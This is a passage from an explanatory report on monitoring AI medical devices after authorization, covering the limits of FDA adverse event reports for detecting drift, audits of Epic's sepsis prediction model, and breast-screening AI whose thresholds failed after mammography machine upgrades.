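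Some of the use problems are still informative. In five reports, a person having a heart attack used a home heart monitor and got a result of "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects irregular rhythms and can't detect a heart attack, during which the rhythm may be normal. At least one of the five delayed seeking help. The manufacturer blamed user error, but five people made the same mistake for the same understandable reason, which suggests a problem with how the device presents its results. This problem is apparent without knowing how many monitors are in use. Case reports work best for failures like this, where each description shows the mechanism.

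Event descriptions often don't show whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. If all of these reports involved the AI, the total share would be about 60%. If none of the 148 did, and many of the 108 were also unrelated to the AI, the share would be well below 25%.

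Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on products in the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleges that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, mislabels parts of the fetus. The report describes no harm to a patient, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that it "does not indicate any safety issue".

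In another 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data appeared on screen, and declined to explain each case fully. The public has no independent way to check Medtronic's conclusions.

The totals also depend on how researchers search for reports and which products they exclude. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 of their 691 devices by matching authorization numbers. Few reports gave an authorization number, so the analysis of 266 reports also searched by manufacturer and product names. It then excluded products whose documents showed no use of machine learning, such as blood glucose meters, which turned up often in its searches. A similar exclusion would remove up to 275 of the 943 reports in Babic's study,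 along with both deaths.

### Why drift does not show up in case reports

None of these analyses identifies drift as a common cause of adverse events, but this is not reassuring, because the reports cannot reveal drift. Its effects show only across many patients, and a report starts when one person notices that something went wrong with a single patient.

Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. It may not have, since even with a perfectly calibrated model, one in five patients given that risk would be healthy. The single case therefore cannot show whether the device malfunctioned.

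Now suppose that the device gives 100 patients a risk of 80% each, and only 30 have the disease. If the model were calibrated, we would expect about 80 to have it, with a standard deviation of 4 (√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2)). The actual number is more than 12 standard deviations lower, so the model is clearly miscalibrated. But no single case among the 70 healthy patients shows this, because one in five patients given an 80% risk by a calibrated model would also be healthy.

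Evidence that a device's predictions have become less accurate builds up quickly when an analyst combines cases. Among patients the device predicts are likely to be ill, the true risk might still be 80%, or it might have fallen to 30%. A single healthy patient is 3.5 times as likely if the risk is 30% (70% against 20%), which is weak evidence that it has fallen. Seven healthy patients and three ill ones are about 340 times as likely if the risk is 30%. But the analyst needs all ten outcomes for this calculation, including the three that seemed to confirm the prediction, and people don't file adverse event reports about patients for whom the device seemed to be right.

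The same applies to a device that only raises an alarm or stays silent. If its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it misses 12 of every 30 septic patients instead of 6. The six additional misses look just like the six that the hospital accepted when it bought the device. A doctor who knows that the product misses some cases has little reason to report another one.

Babic and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that such problems fall outside the reporting rules because they are not adverse events in the legal sense. A device's specifications include its labeling claims, so a device labeled as having 80% sensitivity that now achieves 60% arguably malfunctions under the definition. *21 CFR Part 803* (2024) also mentions "trend analysis" as a way a manufacturer may learn that reportable events call for urgent action. The more serious obstacle is practical, because the duty to report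 begins when a company becomes aware of a problem, and a company that does not measure sensitivity in use will not become aware of its decline.

One could instead look for drift in the number of reports, but that number is the product of three others:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Drift changes how often a device fails per use. MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used or what share of its failures are reported, so a rise in reports, such as the one for TruDi, could come from a change in any of the three.

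A small number of reports is also hard to interpret. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports in Babic's data. In both, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again. Staff often fail to report such events. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists three reasons: they do not realize that a device was involved, they do not know how to report, or they work in a place where people rarely do.

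Drift can even reduce the number of reports. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find unhelpful and stop consulting. They don't think of this as a malfunction, so they don't report it. Suppose doctors use a tool 10,000 times a year, it fails 1% of the time, and they report one failure in twenty. That produces five reports a year. If the failure rate doubles and doctors respond by using the tool half as often, there are still five. If they stop using it, the reports stop too, and the product's record shows no new failures.

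Babic and colleagues compare adverse event reports to crime statistics, which count arrests, not offences. Stroke triage software may be an example of underreporting. The FDA has warned doctors about its misuse, but the analysis of 266 reports searched for such products and found no reports about them.

### How the forms record an AI failure

Even a reporter who suspected drift would have trouble recording it, except in the free-text description. Reports use standard codes, which the FDA aligns with those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. One set describes what the device did wrong. According to Ren and colleagues, its main software category covers ordinary programs and AI together. The IMDRF's 2026 revision changed 43 codes in this set and added none.

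In reports on all devices from June to October 2026, the problem that reporters chose most often was an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result, with 250,506 entries in openFDA, the agency's public data service. That term would cover wrong outputs from AI models as well as faulty readings from devices without AI. None of the 100 most common terms refers to AI, algorithms or drift. In 13,293 entries, the reporter chose a term meaning that no appropriate code was available.

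AI does appear in the codes for the manufacturer's later investigation. One code covers problems with "the training and/or validation" of a model, according to the FDA definition given in CISMeF's *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified*, an entry in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms. A related code covers causes in the training process or its data. Neither definition mentions changes after the device goes into use.

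An IMDRF training manual (2026) explains the codes with an example in which software flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The software misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needs intensive care. The manufacturer finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The recommended codes record a false negative, a training problem, and the harm to the patient.

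But in the example, the problem was noticed only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The update may have caused the failure, or the fault may have been there from the start. None of the recommended codes records the update, so a researcher counting codes would attribute the case to poor training data and not learn that the update may have caused it.

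### Quarterly reports as an alternative

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions in which their devices are used have changed substantially. The same report could cover concept drift and covariate shift. Manufacturers would also submit a performance update after checking whether the device gives similar results for similar patients, and regulators could request results for different demographic groups. These reports would be due even if no patient had been harmed, so they could reveal problems that case reports miss.

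The proposal has several weaknesses. Babic and colleagues admit that "substantial" is vague, and suggest that manufacturers report too much rather than too little. If the makers of all 1,614 authorized AI devices reported every quarter, the FDA would have almost 6,500 reports a year to read. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, though the government says the FDA is still recruiting AI experts.

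The reports might also be impossible to interpret. If a manufacturer reports that the average age of patients has risen from 61 to 66, the model may work less well for older patients, equally well, or better, and the FDA couldn't tell which without comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. Manufacturers will also miss many changes, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that starts ordering a blood test routinely, for example, has no particular reason to tell the company whose software uses the result.

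The proposal suits transfer failure better than drift. Babic and colleagues illustrate concept drift with a tool that hospitals use first in New York and later in California, where patients have different illnesses. This is a difference between two places, and a company usually knows when it starts selling in a new one, so it could report the move before the device harmed anyone there.

They also discuss labels, similar to food labels, that would show which patients a model was trained and tested on. A hospital could use such a label to see that its patients differ from those in the tests, but not to detect that the model had begun to fail.

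The performance update is the most useful part of the proposal, if it states how many patients it covers and how the manufacturer established who was really ill. It would supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks. It would also take much more work than a list of changes, because someone has to collect the true diagnoses, and manufacturers often depend on hospitals for them. A quarterly report can only include results from statistical monitoring that a manufacturer or hospital already does. Makers of authorized sepsis software already have to do this monitoring, so having to report the results would add relatively little work for them.

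## Auditing sepsis predictors in hospitals

An audit of a deployed model compares its outputs with what happened to every patient, including those for whom it seemed to be right. Sepsis predictors suit such audits because they store a new score for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. The auditor extracts the scores, works out who had sepsis and when, and measures how well the scores match those cases. Most published audits concern the Epic Sepsis Model, which reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

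An audit's result depends heavily on how the auditor evaluates the model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) reports AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for the same model at the same hospital, depending on which of the model's scores were counted. Several other choices affect the result almost as much.

### Deciding who had sepsis and when it began

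No single test establishes sepsis, so auditors usually have a computer apply a definition to the hospital's records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's model against three common definitions. Epic released this version in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. The model ran without showing clinicians its scores during 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024.

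| Definition | Events that set the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | A culture or antibiotics, in a patient who also has organ dysfunction | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

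The scores and the patients are the same in every row. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge the quality of hospitals' care, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public health surveillance. All three definitions are defensible, so two published AUCs may differ by 0.09 only because the studies defined sepsis differently.

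Sepsis-3 also depends on what clinicians do, because an infection counts as suspected only if they order a culture and give antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis that nobody recognizes or treats, the audit counts an alert as a false alarm and the absence of one as a correct result. Such an audit therefore can't show whether a model finds the sepsis that doctors overlook, which is arguably the main reason to buy one. Physicians who review the charts afterwards may find some of these cases, but few hospitals could review tens of thousands of charts.

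The Sepsis-3 onset may also come too late to be a useful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). The audit would count an alarm two hours before that onset as early, although these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics five hours before the alarm.

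### Counting patients or counting scores

Most audits count each hospital stay once. The auditor takes the highest score before sepsis began, or of the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis, and checks whether it crossed the alert threshold. An auditor can instead judge every score by whether sepsis followed within a set time.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's sepsis model by stay and by hour, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each stay once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether the highest score of the previous two hours predicted sepsis beginning in the next eight, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

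Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting stays overstates the model's performance. For septic patients, their per-stay analysis used only scores from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. But counting stays can also understate performance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, point out that a longer stay tends to produce a higher maximum score by chance alone. When they matched the observation periods of patients with and without sepsis in their data from Berlin intensive care units, the two methods gave similar AUCs.

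The hour-by-hour AUC of 0.62 may understate the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Giving higher scores soon after arrival therefore couldn't raise the model's AUC, even though 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues also tested how well individual scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and found an AUC of 0.84. Some of the difference is probably also because their hospitals had trained the model on local data, while Tuttle's used Epic's general version.

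### Setting the threshold and the time window

The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one, and the same threshold can catch different shares of septic patients at different hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) examined version 2 in 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To catch 60% of septic patients, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would miss many more septic patients if it used Emory's threshold.

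The auditor also has to decide how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. With a four-hour window, clinicians at the four systems would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. With a 12-hour window they would need 21 to 35, and with a window covering the rest of the stay, only 4 to 8. But the longer window also lowers the AUC, from 0.75–0.86 for the next four hours to 0.72–0.83 for the rest of the stay, probably because sepsis is easier to recognize shortly before it begins. A vendor could therefore quote a high AUC from a short window and a low number of alerts per case from a long one.

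Finally, some scores come after clinicians have begun to test for sepsis or treat it. These scores may be accurate, but clinicians learn little from them that they don't already suspect. If the model's inputs include those tests and treatments, its prediction can in effect be based on the clinicians' own suspicion. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

### The 2021 audit at Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent audit of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital's alert threshold was 6 out of 100, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them while raising alerts in 6,971. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction:

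| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

Positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Alerted patients per true case = 6,971 / 843 ≈ 8

The specificity is 83% (29,775 of 35,903). These figures match the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They include each hospitalization only once, so a nurse who had to respond to repeated alerts about the same patient would need to do more than eight evaluations per case of sepsis.

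Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, as Epic said, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of septic patients it missed at Michigan's threshold. The AUC of 0.63 would not change.

The company also told TechTarget, a trade publisher, that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The auditors had cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the model added little. These were septic patients whom the model flagged and who did not receive antibiotics promptly, and they made up 7% of all septic patients. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one of these patients (6,971 / 183). A hospital might accept that if each evaluation took two minutes and earlier antibiotics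 often saved a life, but the audit measured neither.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, attributes the gap between these figures and the audit's to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

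Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 8:00 and orders a lactate test, then a blood culture at 8:30 and antibiotics at 9:00. If the antibiotics mark the onset, a score from 8:45 counts as an early prediction, although the lactate and culture orders in the record already show that the doctor suspected sepsis. This definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis no clinician recognized, who are probably the hardest to detect. Both effects raise the AUC. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

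An editorial published with the audit offered another explanation, that a model that works in one place or period may not work in another. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan was not one of them. Poor transfer to Michigan, or gradual drift since 2015, could therefore explain part of the gap. But Kamran and colleagues later obtained an AUC of 0.87 at Michigan when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The choice of which scores to count can therefore produce a larger gap than the one between Epic and its auditors, even with no change in the patients.

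### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognized a possible case. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

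| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so under the strictest rule, a nurse who picked patients at random would have found about as many cases per evaluation as one who followed the alerts. The University of Michigan announced that the model was no better than a coin toss, based on the AUC of 0.53 for scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

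Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Prediction is also harder early in a stay because patients' records contain less information, with a median of 22 orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Under the same change of rule, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that the difficulty of predicting earlier accounts for more of the fall than leakage does, although the two models also differ in other ways.

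The AUC of 0.47 is also odd because it is slightly below chance. Unequal observation times may explain this. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the AUC used the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, they had far more time to reach a high score. It may therefore understate how well the model could compare two patients at the same moment. The model would still be unsuitable for clinical use, because calculating the AUC differently wouldn't change the missed cases and false alarms.

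### Differences between hospitals

The clearest evidence of transfer failure comes from the four health systems in Wong's 2026 study. The original model kept running in the background after each system switched to version 2. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, although the model and the definition of sepsis were the same. Drift cannot easily explain a gap between hospitals that used the model at about the same time.

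One reason may be that some hospitals have sicker patients. In the nine-hospital study that Malcom describes, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where patients were sicker, perhaps because other serious illnesses look like sepsis. Version 2 shows the same pattern, even though each system tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two systems that were each a single large referral centre, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. Local training therefore doesn't remove the difference, at least when it's harder at some hospitals to tell which patients have sepsis.

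The choice of patients has a similar effect. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by people the emergency department treated and sent home, most of whom were easy to rank below a septic patient. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at the same hospital, a predictor will look better in an audit of all visits than in one limited to inpatients.

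Do and colleagues found a larger drop when they applied a model trained on American intensive care records to records from Berlin, where its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The Berlin records lacked culture results, so the researchers had to infer infections from antibiotic treatment alone, and this change in the labels may explain some of the drop.

Other models have performed well at new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. Sepsis is easier to predict in emergency department patients, as the Mass General Brigham figures show, and Duke researchers helped test their own model. Even so, AUCs above 0.9 at all four sites are good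 evidence that models do not inevitably fail at new hospitals.

### The surge in alerts during COVID-19

The Michigan audit ended in October 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain its results. A few months later, drift did affect the same model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, with a limit of one per patient per day.

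| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many low-risk patients. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer on the wards would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts to only 14%. The cancellations alone therefore cannot explain the 21%, and the other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had a new disease. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

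This was drift because the inputs had clearly changed, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were critically ill, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. A hospital's model could therefore have kept a stable AUC while producing more alerts than its nurses could handle. Even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines mainly for bacterial infections.

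Slow drift is much harder to find in these audits. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no decline, but less than six months of data cannot rule out a change over several years.

### Newer audits and version 2

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health, pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had a mean AUC of 0.65, below the confidence interval Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic's readmission and end-of-life tools also scored below the company's intervals.

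Epic objected that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to applying the results to version 2, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2. The mean of 0.65 is also limited because it combines studies that defined sepsis differently and counted different scores. It summarizes what auditors have typically found, not how well the model would work at any particular hospital.

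A hospital that turns the model off may go back to an older alert, so the comparison with simple rules matters. In a 2022 survey of US hospitals, CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals* found that 65% used electronic alerts based on the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared Epic's original model with SIRS and two other scoring rules at five hospitals. TechTarget reports that Epic's model was more accurate at higher thresholds, but raised the alarm later and missed more cases. Replacing a SIRS alert with Epic's model would have spared staff some false alarms, but warnings would have come later and more patients with sepsis would have been missed.

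Version 2 outperformed the original at all four systems in Wong's 2026 study and at every threshold. At the setting that caught 60% of septic patients, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, a test the original had failed, version 2's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no decline when they stopped counting scores at orders for cultures or antibiotics, but stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicion, at least at the hospitals in that study.

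The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Version 2 gives unreliable scores in that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Many were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed a prediction, but a hospital that expects the model to cover every septic patient should know that they were excluded.

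False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours. This reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A false alarm soon after arrival can silence an alert the same patient needs a few hours later.

### Whether patients do better

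Accuracy matters only if it leads to better care, and there is less evidence on whether it does. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared visits to two children's emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive alerts. It found that the model performed worse than its vendor had reported, but that care became somewhat faster. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received their first large dose of fluids about 17 minutes earlier.

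After the alerts began, the 30-day death rate among septic children fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals also diagnosed sepsis more often, in 0.34% of visits, up from 0.28%. If the alerts led doctors to recognize milder cases, the death rate among septic children would fall even if the model saved no lives. Per 100,000 visits, these deaths fell only from 16.8 to 15.7.

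The University of California San Diego had a more favourable result with COMPOSER, a model that monitors emergency patients using about 150 variables. Kennedy reports in *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility* that sepsis mortality fell by 17% after the hospitals introduced it. That would be a large benefit, since sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths. But a comparison with an earlier period cannot fully separate the model's effect from other changes in care or in which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. A trial that randomly assigned patients or wards to the alerts would be more convincing. For Epic's original model, Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study of version 2 to measure its effect on deaths.

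A model's success can also distort a later audit, because treatment may prevent the sepsis it predicted. Wong and colleagues describe a different problem. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert looks correct partly because the doctor followed it. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after version 2 arrived, which suggests the effect was small, but their hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model.

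FDA-authorized sepsis tools have much less evidence from routine use than Epic's model does. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.81 for the Sepsis ImmunoScore among 698 patients at hospitals that had not supplied training data. Everyone in the study already had a suspected infection, which makes the task harder than ranking all hospital patients, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for Epic's model. The researchers enrolled the last patient in July 2022, almost two years before the FDA authorized the product. They extracted the records offline and sent blood samples to an outside laboratory to measure two of the inputs, so the study could not show how doctors respond to the score.

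The study of Bayesian Health's device also predates its clearance, and there appears to be no published audit of either product's performance since authorization. Their makers have to monitor that performance for the FDA, but the public can currently learn more from independent studies about a sepsis model the agency never reviewed than about either of these products.

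## Auditing imaging tools in clinics

About three quarters of the AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. In one respect they are easier to audit than sepsis predictors, because a radiologist normally reads the same image and an auditor can compare the two readings. But the image depends on equipment and software that hospitals upgrade, often for reasons unrelated to the AI. An upgrade can therefore change the AI's results overnight, even though neither the model nor the patients have changed.

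### A scanner upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran a program called Mia on stored breast-screening X-rays (mammograms) of 55,916 women, taken between April 2016 and March 2019. Some of the researchers worked for Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1, and a score at or above a threshold means the screening service should recall her for further tests. Nobody used the scores in the women's care.

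At the maker's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. This was a transfer failure, since nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine Grampian used. Mia still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the researchers gave the maker data from 16,204 screens to choose a threshold for the site.

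The new threshold, 0.2938, exposed a second problem. At each of four machines, the share of women that Mia would have recalled jumped on the day that machine received a software upgrade.

| Monthly share of women recalled | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Mia stayed the same throughout. The machines received the upgrade at different times, and Mia's recall rate rose at each machine after that machine's upgrade, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the rise. The first human reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it. This was an update failure, although the update was to the mammography machines rather than the AI.

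It is less clear what in the images caused the jump. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, write that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. They identify the upgrade as Hologic version 1.10.0.412, whereas the Grampian researchers recorded a move from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mackenzie and colleagues list the changes in 1.10.0.412 as a higher X-ray dose for small breasts and optional adjustments to the breast edge and to implants, but do not mention sharpness there.

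The maker then set separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). The researchers tested them on 45,444 screens that the maker had not used to choose them:

| | Women recalled | Cancers caught, of 303 | Women recalled per cancer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 74 |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 21 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 9 |

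The new thresholds removed almost three quarters of the recalls but missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate was still above the UK limit of 9%, though that limit applies to two readers who refer their disagreements to a third. The 303 cancers include only those that routine screening had found. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

Choosing the second threshold was difficult because few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade, and the researchers had to supply 35 more cases from one machine. Any screening service that upgrades its equipment will have this problem, because it will have plenty of new images within weeks but may need many months to collect enough cancer cases to choose a threshold.

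The rise in recalls, by contrast, is easy to detect. In one month, Mia flagged 79 of 332 women whose images came from upgraded machines. At an earlier rate of about 11%, it would have been expected to flag 37, with a standard deviation of about 6. But probably only about three of those women had cancer, far too few to show whether sensitivity had changed. The European Society of Radiology's recommendations, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), ask makers to monitor continuously and to review the data with users every 6 to 12 months. A service that relied on the periodic review alone could recall far too many women for months after an upgrade like Grampian's.

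### What can change around a locked image model

Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They covered seven models from four manufacturers and found large differences, even between machines of the same model:

| What can change | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Software on the machine's workstation | Two to seven versions in use for each model |
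| Image processing | Five different settings among seven Fujifilm machines, and a Siemens setting apparently made for a single centre |
| X-ray dose | Siemens machines set at 80% to 150% of the standard dose |
| Parts | Two designs of anti-scatter grid on the same Hologic model, and several shapes of the paddle that compresses the breast |

The audit shows that Hologic machines do not all give an AI the same kind of mammogram. It did not test any AI, though, and many of these differences may have no effect on one. Developers also tend to train on older images, because they can be sure that a mammogram was normal only after the woman's next screening. By then, some of the software that produced the images may no longer be in use. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest training AI on unprocessed images, whose appearance changes less often, but few hospitals store them. The researchers also warn that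 a hospital sometimes can't reverse an upgrade that worsens the AI's performance.

Scanning protocols matter for other devices too. The maker of one program that detects blood clots in the lungs tested it on CT scans with slices 0.5 to 3 mm thick, so a hospital that switched to thicker slices would be using it outside the tested range. The patients may also change. If doctors start to order head scans for milder injuries, for example, fewer of the scans will show the condition the device is meant to detect, so a larger share of its alerts will be false.

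Google's mammography AI had a similar problem to Mia's. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, a team that includes Google staff, ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds they had set using data from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team reset the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

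The machines may explain part of this. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on an earlier Hologic model. Two companies' products therefore flagged too many women on the same type of machine, which suggests the problem isn't specific to one product. However, the women may also have differed, and the human readers' results changed between 2016 and 2023.

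The AI's ability to rank the images hardly changed. Its AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the 2023 deployment, although the later figure is based on only 73 cancers. This is good evidence that a model can keep most of its accuracy for seven years while its threshold becomes unsuitable.

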